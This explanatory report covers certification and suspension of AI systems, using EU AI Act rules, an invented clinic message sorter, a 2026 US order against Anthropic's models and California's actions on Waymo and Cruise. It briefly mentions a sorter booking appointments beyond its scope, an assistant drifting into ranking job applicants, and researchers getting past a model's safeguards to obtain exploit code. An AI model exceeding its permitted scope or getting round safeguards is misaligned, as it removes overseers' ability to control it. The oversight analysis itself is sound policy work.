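The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. The system must pass a new one after a "substantial modification", even if the same deployer keeps using it (*Article 43.4*, reproduced by myctrl.tools). *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that such a modification is a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* mentions a new operating system or software architecture as changes that may affect compliance.

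If the sorter counts as high-risk and its assessment didn't foresee booking, connecting the calendar would probably be a substantial modification. It would give the system a new purpose and remove the nurse's chance to correct a label before it has any effect. Under the text in activemind.legal's *Article 25*, a deployer that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's obligations, so the clinic could acquire them through a change its IT staff make in one afternoon.

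Other changes are harder to classify. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to judge employees for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings, the change is probably substantial. The answer is less clear if the retailer only extends the system to all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications or adjusts the scoring weights in the supplied settings, or if the supplier replaces the underlying model. Schnurr recommends that the EU publish examples of changes that do and don't count. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared. Such companies would benefit from a narrow definition, but clear examples would also help auditors.

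Under the EU guidance on product rules that Schnurr draws on, a provider doesn't have to repeat tests of anything a substantial modification left unaffected. Shajari's method shares this idea.

The Act's test also works poorly for agents, because its rule on changed purpose assumes that somebody chose the new purpose. A company might give a general-purpose assistant tools and planning abilities, and the assistant might then start ranking job applicants although nobody deployed it for that. A certificate that permits only listed tasks avoids this problem, because ranking applicants would be outside the domain no matter who or what started it.

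None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. Shortly before that, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg wrote in its summary, *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, that systems that are high-risk because of their use must comply by 2 December 2027, and those in regulated products by 2 August 2028.

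### Approving changes in advance

Strict rules on change can keep a known fault in place. Suppose the provider discovers that the sorter labels a message "routine" when a patient describes chest pain as "a bit of heartburn", and that adding one line to its instructions would fix this. If every change suspends the certificate, the clinic must either keep using the sorter with a dangerous fault or do without it. The provider also has less reason to look for such faults.

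Regulators can avoid much of this by approving planned changes beforehand. In the United States, a law from December 2022 lets the FDA, which regulates medical devices, approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. The changes should normally keep the device within its intended use, so such a plan would suit making a sorter more accurate but not adding a booking agent.

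The EU's definition of a substantial modification likewise excludes changes that the provider foresaw in the first assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes are excluded only if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

The clinic's plan could allow the provider to add examples of misunderstood symptoms to the instructions, provided that the tools stay the same and the new version passes a test. Requiring the original score of 188 out of 200 at each level would block most harmless updates, because a sorter that is still exactly 94% accurate would reach that score at a given level about 58% of the time, and at all three levels only about 19% of the time. A better test would be to run the old and new versions on the same messages and count the labels that went from right to wrong.

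Each update should always be compared with the certified version. If it is compared only with the update before it, accuracy could fall from 94% to 89% over five updates, losing one percentage point each time, which is too little for the test to detect reliably.

An approved change to one system can also make another perform worse. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital has one system that estimates the risk of surgery and a second that uses those estimates to decide how readily to raise an alarm after an operation. An update covered by an approved plan makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The second system's makers tested it with the old estimates, so it may now perform worse even though it hasn't changed. A plan should therefore name the systems that use the updated system's output and require testing them too.

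No plan can describe every urgent repair. The certification body could let the provider remove a tool or a permission at once and report it afterwards, since a removal rarely gives a system new powers. Zhou's check would not allow this, because removing a tool changes the hash just as adding one does. To reduce interruptions, Zhou suggests approving a range of versions, such as any version 2 of a search tool, but this also lets in new code that nobody has examined.

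A vague plan would defeat the purpose of the rule. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A plan that allowed "improvements to patient service", for example, could cover the calendar. The certification body should approve only changes specific enough to test.

### Changes that justify suspension after one occurrence

A low reference score may be due to chance, so it makes sense to wait for more evidence before suspending the certificate. But if the calendar's log shows that the sorter booked an appointment for a real patient, a second booking would add little proof and might harm another patient. One occurrence should therefore be enough to suspend the certificate if the records prove it and the system has acted on real cases in a way that the certificate's evidence doesn't cover.

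| Event at the clinic | Response after one occurrence |
|---|---|
| The sorter books a real appointment, or another program does so from its labels | Suspend |
| The clinic decides that nurses no longer need to read every message that day | Suspend |
| A model outside the approved plan labels real messages | Suspend, unless the provider restores the certified model the same day and nurses recheck the labels |
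| Someone adds a booking tool, but the software blocks it | Raise a flag and find out who added it |
| Nurses fall behind on one busy day | Raise a flag |
| The provider makes a change that the plan allows | Record it |
| The provider removes a tool | Record it and check that nothing else depended on it |

The clinic should first disconnect the calendar, which may be enough to restore the certified system within five minutes. But the booking shows that staff could give the sorter new powers without anyone's approval, and the certification body can't rely on the rest of the record until somebody has checked what else they changed. Restricting the certificate wouldn't help, because the operating domain never included booking, so there is nothing to remove.

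A change of model should suspend the certificate because the accuracy result doesn't apply to the new model. At 200 messages a day, the clinic would sort 1,000 messages with an untested model in a working week. The case for suspension is weaker here, though, since the new model may well be better, and the company hosting the model might replace it without telling the provider or the clinic. The exception for a same-day return to the certified version means the nurses don't lose their sorted list over a brief mistake, and it gives the provider a reason to keep that version ready.

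## When a certificate should be restricted or suspended

One real booking by the clinic's sorter is enough to suspend its certificate, but most faults are less clear. Accuracy may fall at one urgency level, or receptionists may forward a few messages from parents in a busy week. The certification body then has to decide whether to leave the certificate unchanged, restrict it, suspend it or withdraw it. European law and ISO's standards allow all four choices but give little guidance on when to make each one.

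### Existing rules

If a notified body finds that a high-risk system no longer meets the requirements the EU's AI Act sets for such systems, Article 44 of the Act requires it to suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the fault. The provider can avoid this by correcting the fault by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons for its decision, and the provider has a right to appeal. Article 44 doesn't specify whether a suspension stays in force during the appeal, which could continue after the fault has been corrected.

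A deadline suits a slow decline in accuracy, but a sorter that has started to label chest pain "routine" is an urgent case, which other articles cover. The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall its system if it has reason to think the system breaks the rules. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

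These rules don't deal well with out-of-domain use. If receptionists forward parents' messages against the instructions, the sorter may still meet every requirement, so Article 44 would probably give the notified body no reason to suspend its certificate. The clinic would be breaking its duty to follow the instructions, but it could comply by stopping the forwarding. If a certificate is meant to depend on how people use a system, it needs a separate rule for misuse.

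The duties of providers and deployers don't apply yet. Those of deployers start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). Article 44, which lets notified bodies suspend certificates, is in Section 5 of Chapter III (Holistic AI, *Article 44*). The amended timetable (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*) doesn't postpone that section, so Article 44 has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the requirements it enforces are in Section 2, which starts on the later dates. Until then, a notified body has no requirements in force to justify a suspension.

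Many systems will remain outside these rules even after 2028. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendment, the rules cover a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Notified bodies can apply to assess two kinds of system under the amendment, AI in regulated products and biometric systems. The clinic's sorter would therefore need a notified body's certificate only if it counted as a regulated product, such as a medical device.

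A notified body that suspends a certificate must tell the other notified bodies, according to Holistic AI's *Article 45*. This makes it harder for a provider to take the system to another body without disclosing the suspension.

Certification bodies also use ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, in voluntary schemes. Once a body confirms that a product fails the requirements, it must respond. It may keep the certificate in force with conditions such as extra checks, reduce its scope, suspend it or withdraw it. The standard doesn't set a threshold for each response, so the people who write a scheme for AI systems would have to do that.

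ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires bodies that certify management systems to suspend a certificate if the holder persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, refuses the required audits or asks for a suspension. Most suspensions should last no more than six months. If the holder hasn't solved the problem by the body's deadline, the body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

The sorter is a product, so this standard wouldn't govern its certificate, but the same approach would suit the clinic. A run of low scores counts as a persistent failure and a single unauthorised booking as a serious one. Voluntary suspension would also be useful, because the clinic could ask for it without having done anything wrong, for example if half the nurses had flu and the rest couldn't read every message the same day.

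### Permission that lapses by itself

Some recent proposals would make suspension automatic. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, treats permission to use a system as a continuing state that software can check at any time. A system gets five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. It is approved for a particular use in a particular country only if every score reaches its own threshold:

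approved if R ≥ τ_R, A ≥ τ_A, E ≥ τ_E, C ≥ τ_C and T ≥ τ_T

High accuracy can't make up for weak human control, which is the right result when a sorting system starts booking appointments. The authority can suspend or revoke approval after a serious incident, if the evidence proves wrong or incomplete, if the system changes beyond its approved scope, or if regulators raise a threshold. Suspension is automatic if new data push a score below its threshold.

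Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, but high scores lead to approval under the formula. The formula makes sense only if the scale is reversed, so that 100 means safest. The score for effects on third parties has the same problem. The paper reports no trial of the method and describes no way to appeal.

Its rule for safety-critical systems, which requires the whole confidence interval around each score to be above the threshold, would also cause constant false alarms if the clinic applied it to weekly tests. The clinic's original pass mark of 188 out of 200 worked in a similar way, and under it an unchanged sorter would lose its approval after roughly four tests in five. The body should want strong evidence that a system is good enough before granting a certificate, and reasonable evidence that the system no longer is before suspending one.

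*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a milder approach for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer held. They would combine occasional deep assessments with reviews after major changes and continuous automated checks. The contributors include staff of AIUC and UL Solutions, which sell certification and would gain from more frequent audits, but the idea is still sensible.

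A finding can lapse without anyone being at fault. If the clinic merges with a neighbouring practice whose patients are much older, the patients in the accuracy test no longer represent the clinic's patients, and the accuracy finding lapses. The certification body could mark the finding "out of date" and arrange a new test within a month. Calling this a suspension would suggest misconduct and might discourage other clinics from reporting mergers.

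A certificate can lapse automatically only if software can check the assumption behind it, which is another reason to replace the vague entries in the clinic's record with fixed limits.

### What patients lose when the sorter stops

Suspension also makes patients with urgent messages wait longer. Suppose 60 messages are waiting when the clinic opens, and one nurse reads them at a minute each. Without the sorter, the nurse reads them in order of arrival and finishes reading an urgent message after 30.5 minutes on average.

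With the sorter, the nurse starts with the messages labelled urgent. If there are five of these, the nurse finishes with one after three minutes on average. An urgent message with the wrong label is among the other 55, and the nurse finishes with it after 33 minutes on average. If the sorter recognises a share a of the urgent messages, the average wait in minutes is:

3a + 33(1 − a)

This gives 4.8 minutes at 94% accuracy, 6 minutes at 90% and 7.5 minutes at 85%. Urgent messages would reach a nurse much sooner with a sorter than without one, even if the sorter had become clearly worse than its certificate requires.

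The calculation assumes that the nurse reads every message equally carefully. If nurses only skim anything labelled "routine", a wrong label does more damage than a delay. An average can also hide a fault that affects the most serious messages. These risks are a good reason to turn the sorter off after a sudden drop in accuracy and have nurses read messages in order of arrival for a day or two, while someone finds the cause. They don't justify keeping it off for a month after a small drop that the clinic understands.

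The result changes if the clinic drops the rule that a nurse reads every message on the day it arrives. If "routine" messages then wait two days on average, and the sorter gives that label to 3% of urgent messages, those errors alone add 0.03 × 48 hours, or about 86 minutes, to the average wait for urgent messages. Patients would then be better off without the sorter, even though its accuracy is still 94%. The decision to suspend the certificate therefore depends at least as much on the human check as on the test score.

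If every flag led to a suspension, false alarms would cause 52 × 0.028 ≈ 1.5 suspensions a year for an unchanged sorter. At two weeks each, patients would lose the sorter for nearly three weeks a year. Waiting for the CUSUM alarm would prevent nearly all of these suspensions, but it would take just over a week longer to detect a drop to 90%.

Staff may also replace a suspended system with something worse. If the receptionists start pasting patients' messages into a general chatbot to find the urgent ones, the clinic will have replaced a tested system with an untested one. A suspension notice should therefore specify what the clinic should do instead, and the certification body should check that staff are doing it.

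### Notice, correction and appeal

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) addresses a related problem with AI agents that act inside a person's account on a platform such as a shopping site. The platform may block an agent for good reasons, such as fraud or overload, but it may also do so to protect its own competing products. Under the paper's proposal, a certified agent would have protected access, and the platform could suspend it only for documented violations.

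An emergency suspension would have a time limit and need logged technical reasons. If the risk was disputed or the agent's provider could fix it, the provider would get notice, a chance to correct the fault, an appeal and a way to be certified again.

Zhang and Xu's economic model shows why suspension should be predictable. If a platform can shut an agent out at will, the agent's provider has less reason to invest in making it work well there. In a simulated shopping market, the provider invested 47% of the ideal amount when the platform had full control and 94% when a certificate protected the agent's access. Zhang and Xu chose the model's values to illustrate the mechanism, so these figures aren't estimates for real companies. Almost all the gain from the certificate came from the extra investment, and very little came from lower risk. The model therefore supports clear rules for suspension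 better than it supports certification as a safety measure.

If the certification body could suspend the certificate without explanation, the clinic's staff would also have less reason to spend weeks fitting the sorter to their triage guide and training nurses to use it.

EU law gives some companies safeguards of this kind. The amendment puts the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in charge of enforcing the Act for many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. Before it decides that a company has broken the rules, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings, and the company can see the file. The company can offer commitments, which become binding and end the case if the AI Office accepts them. The AI Office can reopen the case if the company breaks a commitment or gave misleading information. The clinic's certification body could use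 the same approach. For instance, if receptionists keep forwarding parents' messages, the clinic could commit to removing the forwarding button by Friday.

Safeguards take time, so the certification body needs a faster procedure for dangerous faults. It could suspend the certificate immediately for up to 14 days and give its reasons the same day. To continue the suspension, the body would have to confirm it in writing before the 14 days ended. An appeal shouldn't automatically lift an emergency suspension, because otherwise a clinic could keep a dangerous system running just by appealing.

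### The US order of June 2026

A US case shows how a restriction on some users can stop a system for everyone. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of partners working on computer security. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

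The government imposed this restriction through export controls, citing national security, and no certificate was involved. The case is still useful evidence of what happens when an authority suddenly restricts a widely used AI system.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

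In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that such a narrow weakness didn't justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop almost all new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe systems, but wanted a fair and transparent legal process.

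The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, but if its account is right, the shutdown gave little protection against this technique, because an attacker could have used another model.

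The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, it let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number at around 100. On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, as Fortune (2026) also reported. Fable 5 had been unavailable for about two and a half weeks.

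Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to the Commerce Secretary's letter, quoted in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, the company also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. The new filter blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did, so the incident still affected some users after access returned.

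There is less evidence about how much the shutdown harmed people. Shivaram's *Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation* describes confusion, disruption and doubts about the government's legal authority, but gives no figures for harm to users. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the episode a warning about relying too heavily on certain models.

A restriction on a certificate has to be one the deployer can enforce. Suppose tests show that the clinic's sorter does badly on messages from patients over 80. The clinic's records contain every account holder's age, so its software can send those messages straight to a nurse and keep sorting the rest. If the sorter instead does badly on messages from people who learned English as adults, the clinic has no record of who they are. To exclude them, it would have to switch the sorter off for everyone or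 ask all its patients a new question. Before restricting a certificate, the certification body should ask the clinic how it would apply the restriction immediately.

### Triggers and responses for the clinic

The table below gives one possible set of rules for the invented clinic. The rules depend on the clinic's software stopping the sorter when the signed status changes to "suspended".

| Trigger | Example | Response | Chance to correct or reply |
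|---|---|---|---|
| One minor flag | 176 of 200 "soon" messages labelled correctly | The certificate stays in force while the tester investigates and tests new messages | Not needed, since nothing has been taken away |
| Repeated flags | The CUSUM total reaches 1,000, or parents' messages keep arriving after a warning | Restrict the certificate if the clinic can enforce the restriction; otherwise suspend it | Ten working days to correct the fault first |
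| Undeclared capability | The sorter books a real appointment | Disconnect the tool and suspend at once | After suspension, with a decision within 14 days |
| Actual harm | A patient becomes seriously ill after the sorter labels an urgent message "routine" | Suspend for up to 14 days, unless an investigation within one working day shows that the error was isolated and the nurses' check worked | During the investigation |
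| Concealment | Someone deletes logs or sends test messages to a better model | Suspend at once, and withdraw the certificate if the evidence confirms it | A written reply before withdrawal |

The case for automatic suspension is strongest where people have reasons to delay. A certification body may hesitate to suspend a customer that pays its fees, and the clinic may not want to lose its sorted list in a busy week. A fixed rule removes some of that pressure. It is also faster, because software can stop the sorter even when nobody at the certification body is working.

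Automatic rules also have weaknesses. Someone with a few patient accounts could send messages about invented children until the resulting flags triggered a suspension. If the software required a fresh certificate status every day, a one-day outage at the certification body would switch off the sorter and every other system the body had certified. A grace period of three days would prevent most of these shutdowns. It would also delay real suspensions if the status service was down, but the clinic could still disconnect a dangerous tool itself.

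Suspension should therefore be automatic only when it rests on facts that a program can establish, such as a booking in the calendar's log or a model that isn't on the approved list. A person should decide when the evidence is statistical or depends on what a message means, so the table leaves flags about accuracy and parents' messages to a person. Ten working days is a reasonable time to correct these problems, because a sorter that is 90% accurate still gets urgent messages to a nurse sooner than no sorter would. The certification body should shorten the deadline if the errors are mostly in urgent messages or if the nurses have fallen behind.

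**Actual harm** is the hardest trigger to set, because the certificate allows for some wrong labels. If ten urgent messages arrive each working day and the sorter gets 94% of them right, it mislabels about three a week. One harmed patient is therefore weak evidence that the sorter has got worse.

The nurses are supposed to catch the sorter's labeling errors. If they read all the messages within an hour, a wrong label can delay a message by an hour at most. When a patient comes to serious harm after a wrong label, either that hour mattered, as it might in a heart attack, or the nurses' check failed. The investigator can look up when a nurse opened the message and test the sorter on several similar ones. If the nurse opened it within minutes and the sorter labels the similar messages correctly, suspending the certificate would probably do patients more harm than good. If the message went unread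 until the next day, the clinic has broken a condition of the certificate, and the certification body should suspend it however accurate the sorter is.

**Concealment** needs a harsher response than the fault it hides. Suppose a clinic that reports a fault loses its sorter for two weeks, and a clinic that hides one is caught one time in five. Hiding the fault then loses the clinic less time on average, unless being caught means losing the sorter for more than ten weeks. If the certification body withdraws the certificate and a new one takes three months (13 weeks), a clinic that hides a fault loses 13/5 = 2.6 weeks on average, so reporting is the better choice. A body that catches fewer than about 15% of hidden faults would need a larger penalty.

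Concealment also makes other evidence unreliable. If the clinic has deleted one week's logs, the certification body can't trust the rest without checking them independently. California regulators also treated concealment seriously in their 2023 decision on the driverless-car company Cruise.

Records can go missing without anyone concealing them, for example when a full disk stops a system from saving its logs. EU law will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The clinic's certificate could require the same and treat an unexplained gap as a flag. A gap that begins an hour after the certification body asks for the logs is good reason to suspend the certificate while the body investigates.

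## What happened when California restricted driverless cars

The clinic and its certification body are invented, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has made similar decisions about real driverless cars. In October 2023 it suspended Cruise's driverless-car permits after a serious accident, partly because it believed the company had withheld information. In November 2026 it took a narrower step against Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo's cars may still drive themselves on ordinary streets in the state, but not on freeways.

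A California permit differs from a certificate in that a public authority issues it and a company can't legally run driverless cars without the permit. But it also depends on a written operating domain, and the Waymo order shows what happens when an authority removes part of that domain after repeated faults.

### What the permit covers

California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules the state adopted in April 2026, requires a company applying for a permit to identify the operating domain of its cars and certify that they are designed to be incapable of driving themselves anywhere else. The company must also list the conditions that the cars can't handle reliably and describe what a car will do if it meets one. Most companies must first test their cars for at least 50,000 miles across the domain.

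The domain in Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) includes every type of road, every speed limit, every hour of the day, and all rain and fog. The only weather it excludes for driverless cars is widespread snow or ice on the road. The main limit is the mapped area, which the DMV expanded in November 2025 to include the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

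The statement doesn't mention construction zones, so a Waymo that enters a closed lane on a permitted freeway is arguably driving badly inside its operating domain, not leaving it. The case is therefore a better precedent for restricting a certificate than for detecting use outside the domain.

A company needs the DMV's approval before it adds a type of road, an area or a vehicle model, changes the hours, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. The California Public Utilities Commission (2026), which separately decides whether a company may charge fares, confirms that the approval must come first. New software isn't among the changes that need approval. The clinic's record is stricter because it requires a new assessment for any change to the sorter's model. California's approach lets a company repair a fault quickly, but the repair can be on the road before the DMV has examined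 it.

### When the DMV can act

Under the rules, the DMV can act on more grounds than a typical certification body can. The table lists some of these grounds beside their nearest equivalents at the clinic.

| Ground | When the DMV may act | Similar event at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| The cars have autonomous functions that the company didn't disclose | At once | The sorter books appointments |
| The company misrepresented safety information | At once | The clinic hides a fault |
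| The driving software is under an open federal recall | At once, for the recalled vehicles | The provider announces a fault but has no fix yet |
| The cars pose an imminent hazard | At once | The sorter starts to label chest pain "routine" |
| The company ignored a request for information | After 30 days' notice | The clinic doesn't hand over its logs |
| The cars pose an unreasonable risk of accident | After 30 days' notice | Accuracy has declined for months |

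The DMV can restrict a permit instead of suspending it, by cutting the number of cars, removing an area or a type of road, shortening the hours or requiring a person on board. If the restriction takes effect immediately, the company has five days to ask for a hearing, and the DMV must hold one within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. To end it, the company submits data on how it has dealt with the fault, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied.

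### Waymo's year on the freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The first known incidents happened in Phoenix, where cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo limited its freeway driving until it improved how the cars responded to closures.

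On 18 May, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between the cones beside a closed lane and into active construction. The cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and decided on 8 June to issue a recall. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

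The recall was a software update, which all the cars that could drive themselves received between 16 and 29 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them priority over other freeway hazards and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned roadworks and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

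Waymo first returned to freeways on 25 June, according to the recall report. Public rides resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, as Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported. Waymo said the service would include areas with construction, according to Gizmodo. Freeways were already in the approved domain, and returning to them isn't on the rules' list of changes that need prior approval.

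The incidents then started again. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* cites a later federal filing that lists eight closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic while crews cleared debris. Several officers had to block it with their cars, and a video drew more than 3.3 million views, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

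On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It called them an "imminent hazard", the rules' test for acting without notice. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* quotes a DMV spokesperson who linked the decision to the incidents of 18 May. The restriction has no end date. Before it can be lifted, Waymo has to show that it has taken effective corrective action, with evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

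Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets, although California had no power to require this. It kept operating on ordinary streets, where it provides over half a million trips a week. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* points out that losing the freeways could make rides longer and change what they cost.

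On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall, and is keeping the cars off freeways for now. The other follows a crash on 8 May, when a car stopped for a police officer's hand signal, lost sight of the officer and drove into another vehicle. Waymo finished the update for that recall on 6 November.

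Under the DMV's rules, the freeway recall is another ground for immediately suspending the permit for every recalled car on every kind of road. The DMV had left the street service running when Waymo announced the recalls, which suggests that it sees the fault as limited to freeways.

### Waymo's safety figures

Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was 76% lower than that of human drivers, although its researchers warned that differences in reporting make the comparison difficult (*Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*). The Los Angeles Times found that crashes per million miles are falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*).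 The number of accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled last year, but the company also put more cars on the road.

These figures don't resolve the DMV's concern. The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions, so crash rates don't include them. An average over millions of miles is also weak evidence about safety on the short stretches where people work on foot behind a row of cones.

The figures do matter when judging the harm the restriction could do. If Waymos crash less often than human drivers on freeways, some passengers will be less safe in the taxis they take instead. The DMV in effect gave more weight to a specific danger to road workers than to a possible benefit to passengers. That was reasonable after the earlier fix had failed, but it becomes harder to justify the longer the restriction lasts.

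### The suspension of Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test cars without a driver, effective immediately. It had concluded that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

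As its second reason, the DMV said that Cruise had first shown it video that ended when the car stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said that it had shown the whole video. Later, a law firm that Cruise had hired reported that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video to officials but had internet trouble, and that they hadn't pointed out the dragging.

Both reasons applied to Cruise's whole operating domain. A robotaxi may need to pull over after a collision on any street, so barring Cruise from one type of road wouldn't have removed the danger. If the DMV couldn't trust Cruise's account of one accident, it had less reason to trust the rest of the company's evidence. Because the two reasons arose together, the case doesn't show whether the DMV would have suspended the permits only because Cruise withheld information.

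The DMV also had fewer formal options in 2023. The older rule, in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, is titled "Suspension or Revocation of Permit", while the 2026 version adds restriction. The DMV got Cruise to halve its fleet in August 2023 after a collision with a fire engine, but it needed Cruise's agreement. The 2026 rules let the DMV impose such a reduction.

### When a fault returns after a fix

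Waymo made changes after the April incidents and again after the May ones, but its cars still drove into closed lanes in the autumn. The DMV treated this as a recurrence because the cars kept ending up among road workers. An engineer might count the incidents as different faults, since the cars missed signs in Phoenix and drove between cones in the Bay Area, and Waymo attributes the latest incidents to unusual circumstances.

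A certification body should count faults the same way. Suppose the provider corrects how the sorter handles chest pain that patients describe as heartburn. A month later, the sorter labels a stroke "routine" because the patient writes that an arm has "gone to sleep". The certification body should count this as a repeat, even though the provider could call it a new fault, because the sorter has again given an urgent message the lowest label.

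It's harder to tell whether Waymo's fix helped at all. The June recall report lists 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and refers to others without counting them. The later filing lists 11 in the 40 days to 9 November. The two rates look similar, but Waymo may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn, which would mean the cars had improved. The DMV requires quarterly reports of each car's total driverless miles, but not a breakdown by type of road. A certificate that allows repairs should require the provider to report both how often the system fails and how often it meets the situation that caused the fault.

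Waymo's problem with school buses followed a similar course. The company updated its software in late 2025 after its cars passed stopped buses with flashing lights. In November 2026 federal investigators began examining whether the update had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

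### Removing part of the domain

The restriction on Waymo shows how useful it is for an authority to be able to remove one part of an operating domain without affecting the rest. Waymo's cars have maps, so the company can plan routes that avoid freeways. In June 2026, Anthropic had no comparable way to exclude only foreign users.

However, the DMV barred the cars from all freeways, even though the danger was in closed lanes. A narrower order to stay out of freeway construction zones would have depended on the cars recognising those zones, which they had failed to do. Maps help only with planned and reported roadworks, and can't show where police will hold back traffic to clear debris.

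The same reasoning applies to the clinic. If the sorter handles messages about new medicines badly and is also bad at recognising them, the certification body should exclude a larger group that ordinary software can identify, such as all messages from patients whose prescriptions changed in the past month, instead of relying on the sorter to leave the right messages for a nurse.

A company can also narrow its domain itself. After one of its cars entered a flooded road in Texas, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as a temporary remedy. All the affected cars had these changes by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA. In May, Waymo still had to pause service in Texas and Georgia because cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reported. Tighter weather limits apparently weren't an adequate substitute for recognising deep water.

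### Learning from incidents instead of tests

Evidence of the fault with closed lanes came from cars carrying passengers, from the Highway Patrol and from a widely shared video. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a scheduled test revealed it. The rules require testing before a company gets a permit, but after that they rely mostly on reports of what goes wrong. A robotaxi company must report collisions and cars that get stuck, but neither report covers a car that enters a closed lane and then leaves it. The DMV can ask about such an incident only after hearing of it.

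Police officers now have a formal way to alert the DMV when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) describes how officers in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in September 2025 but couldn't issue a ticket because the car had no driver. Since July 2026, an officer has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must send to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer reports a danger to others.

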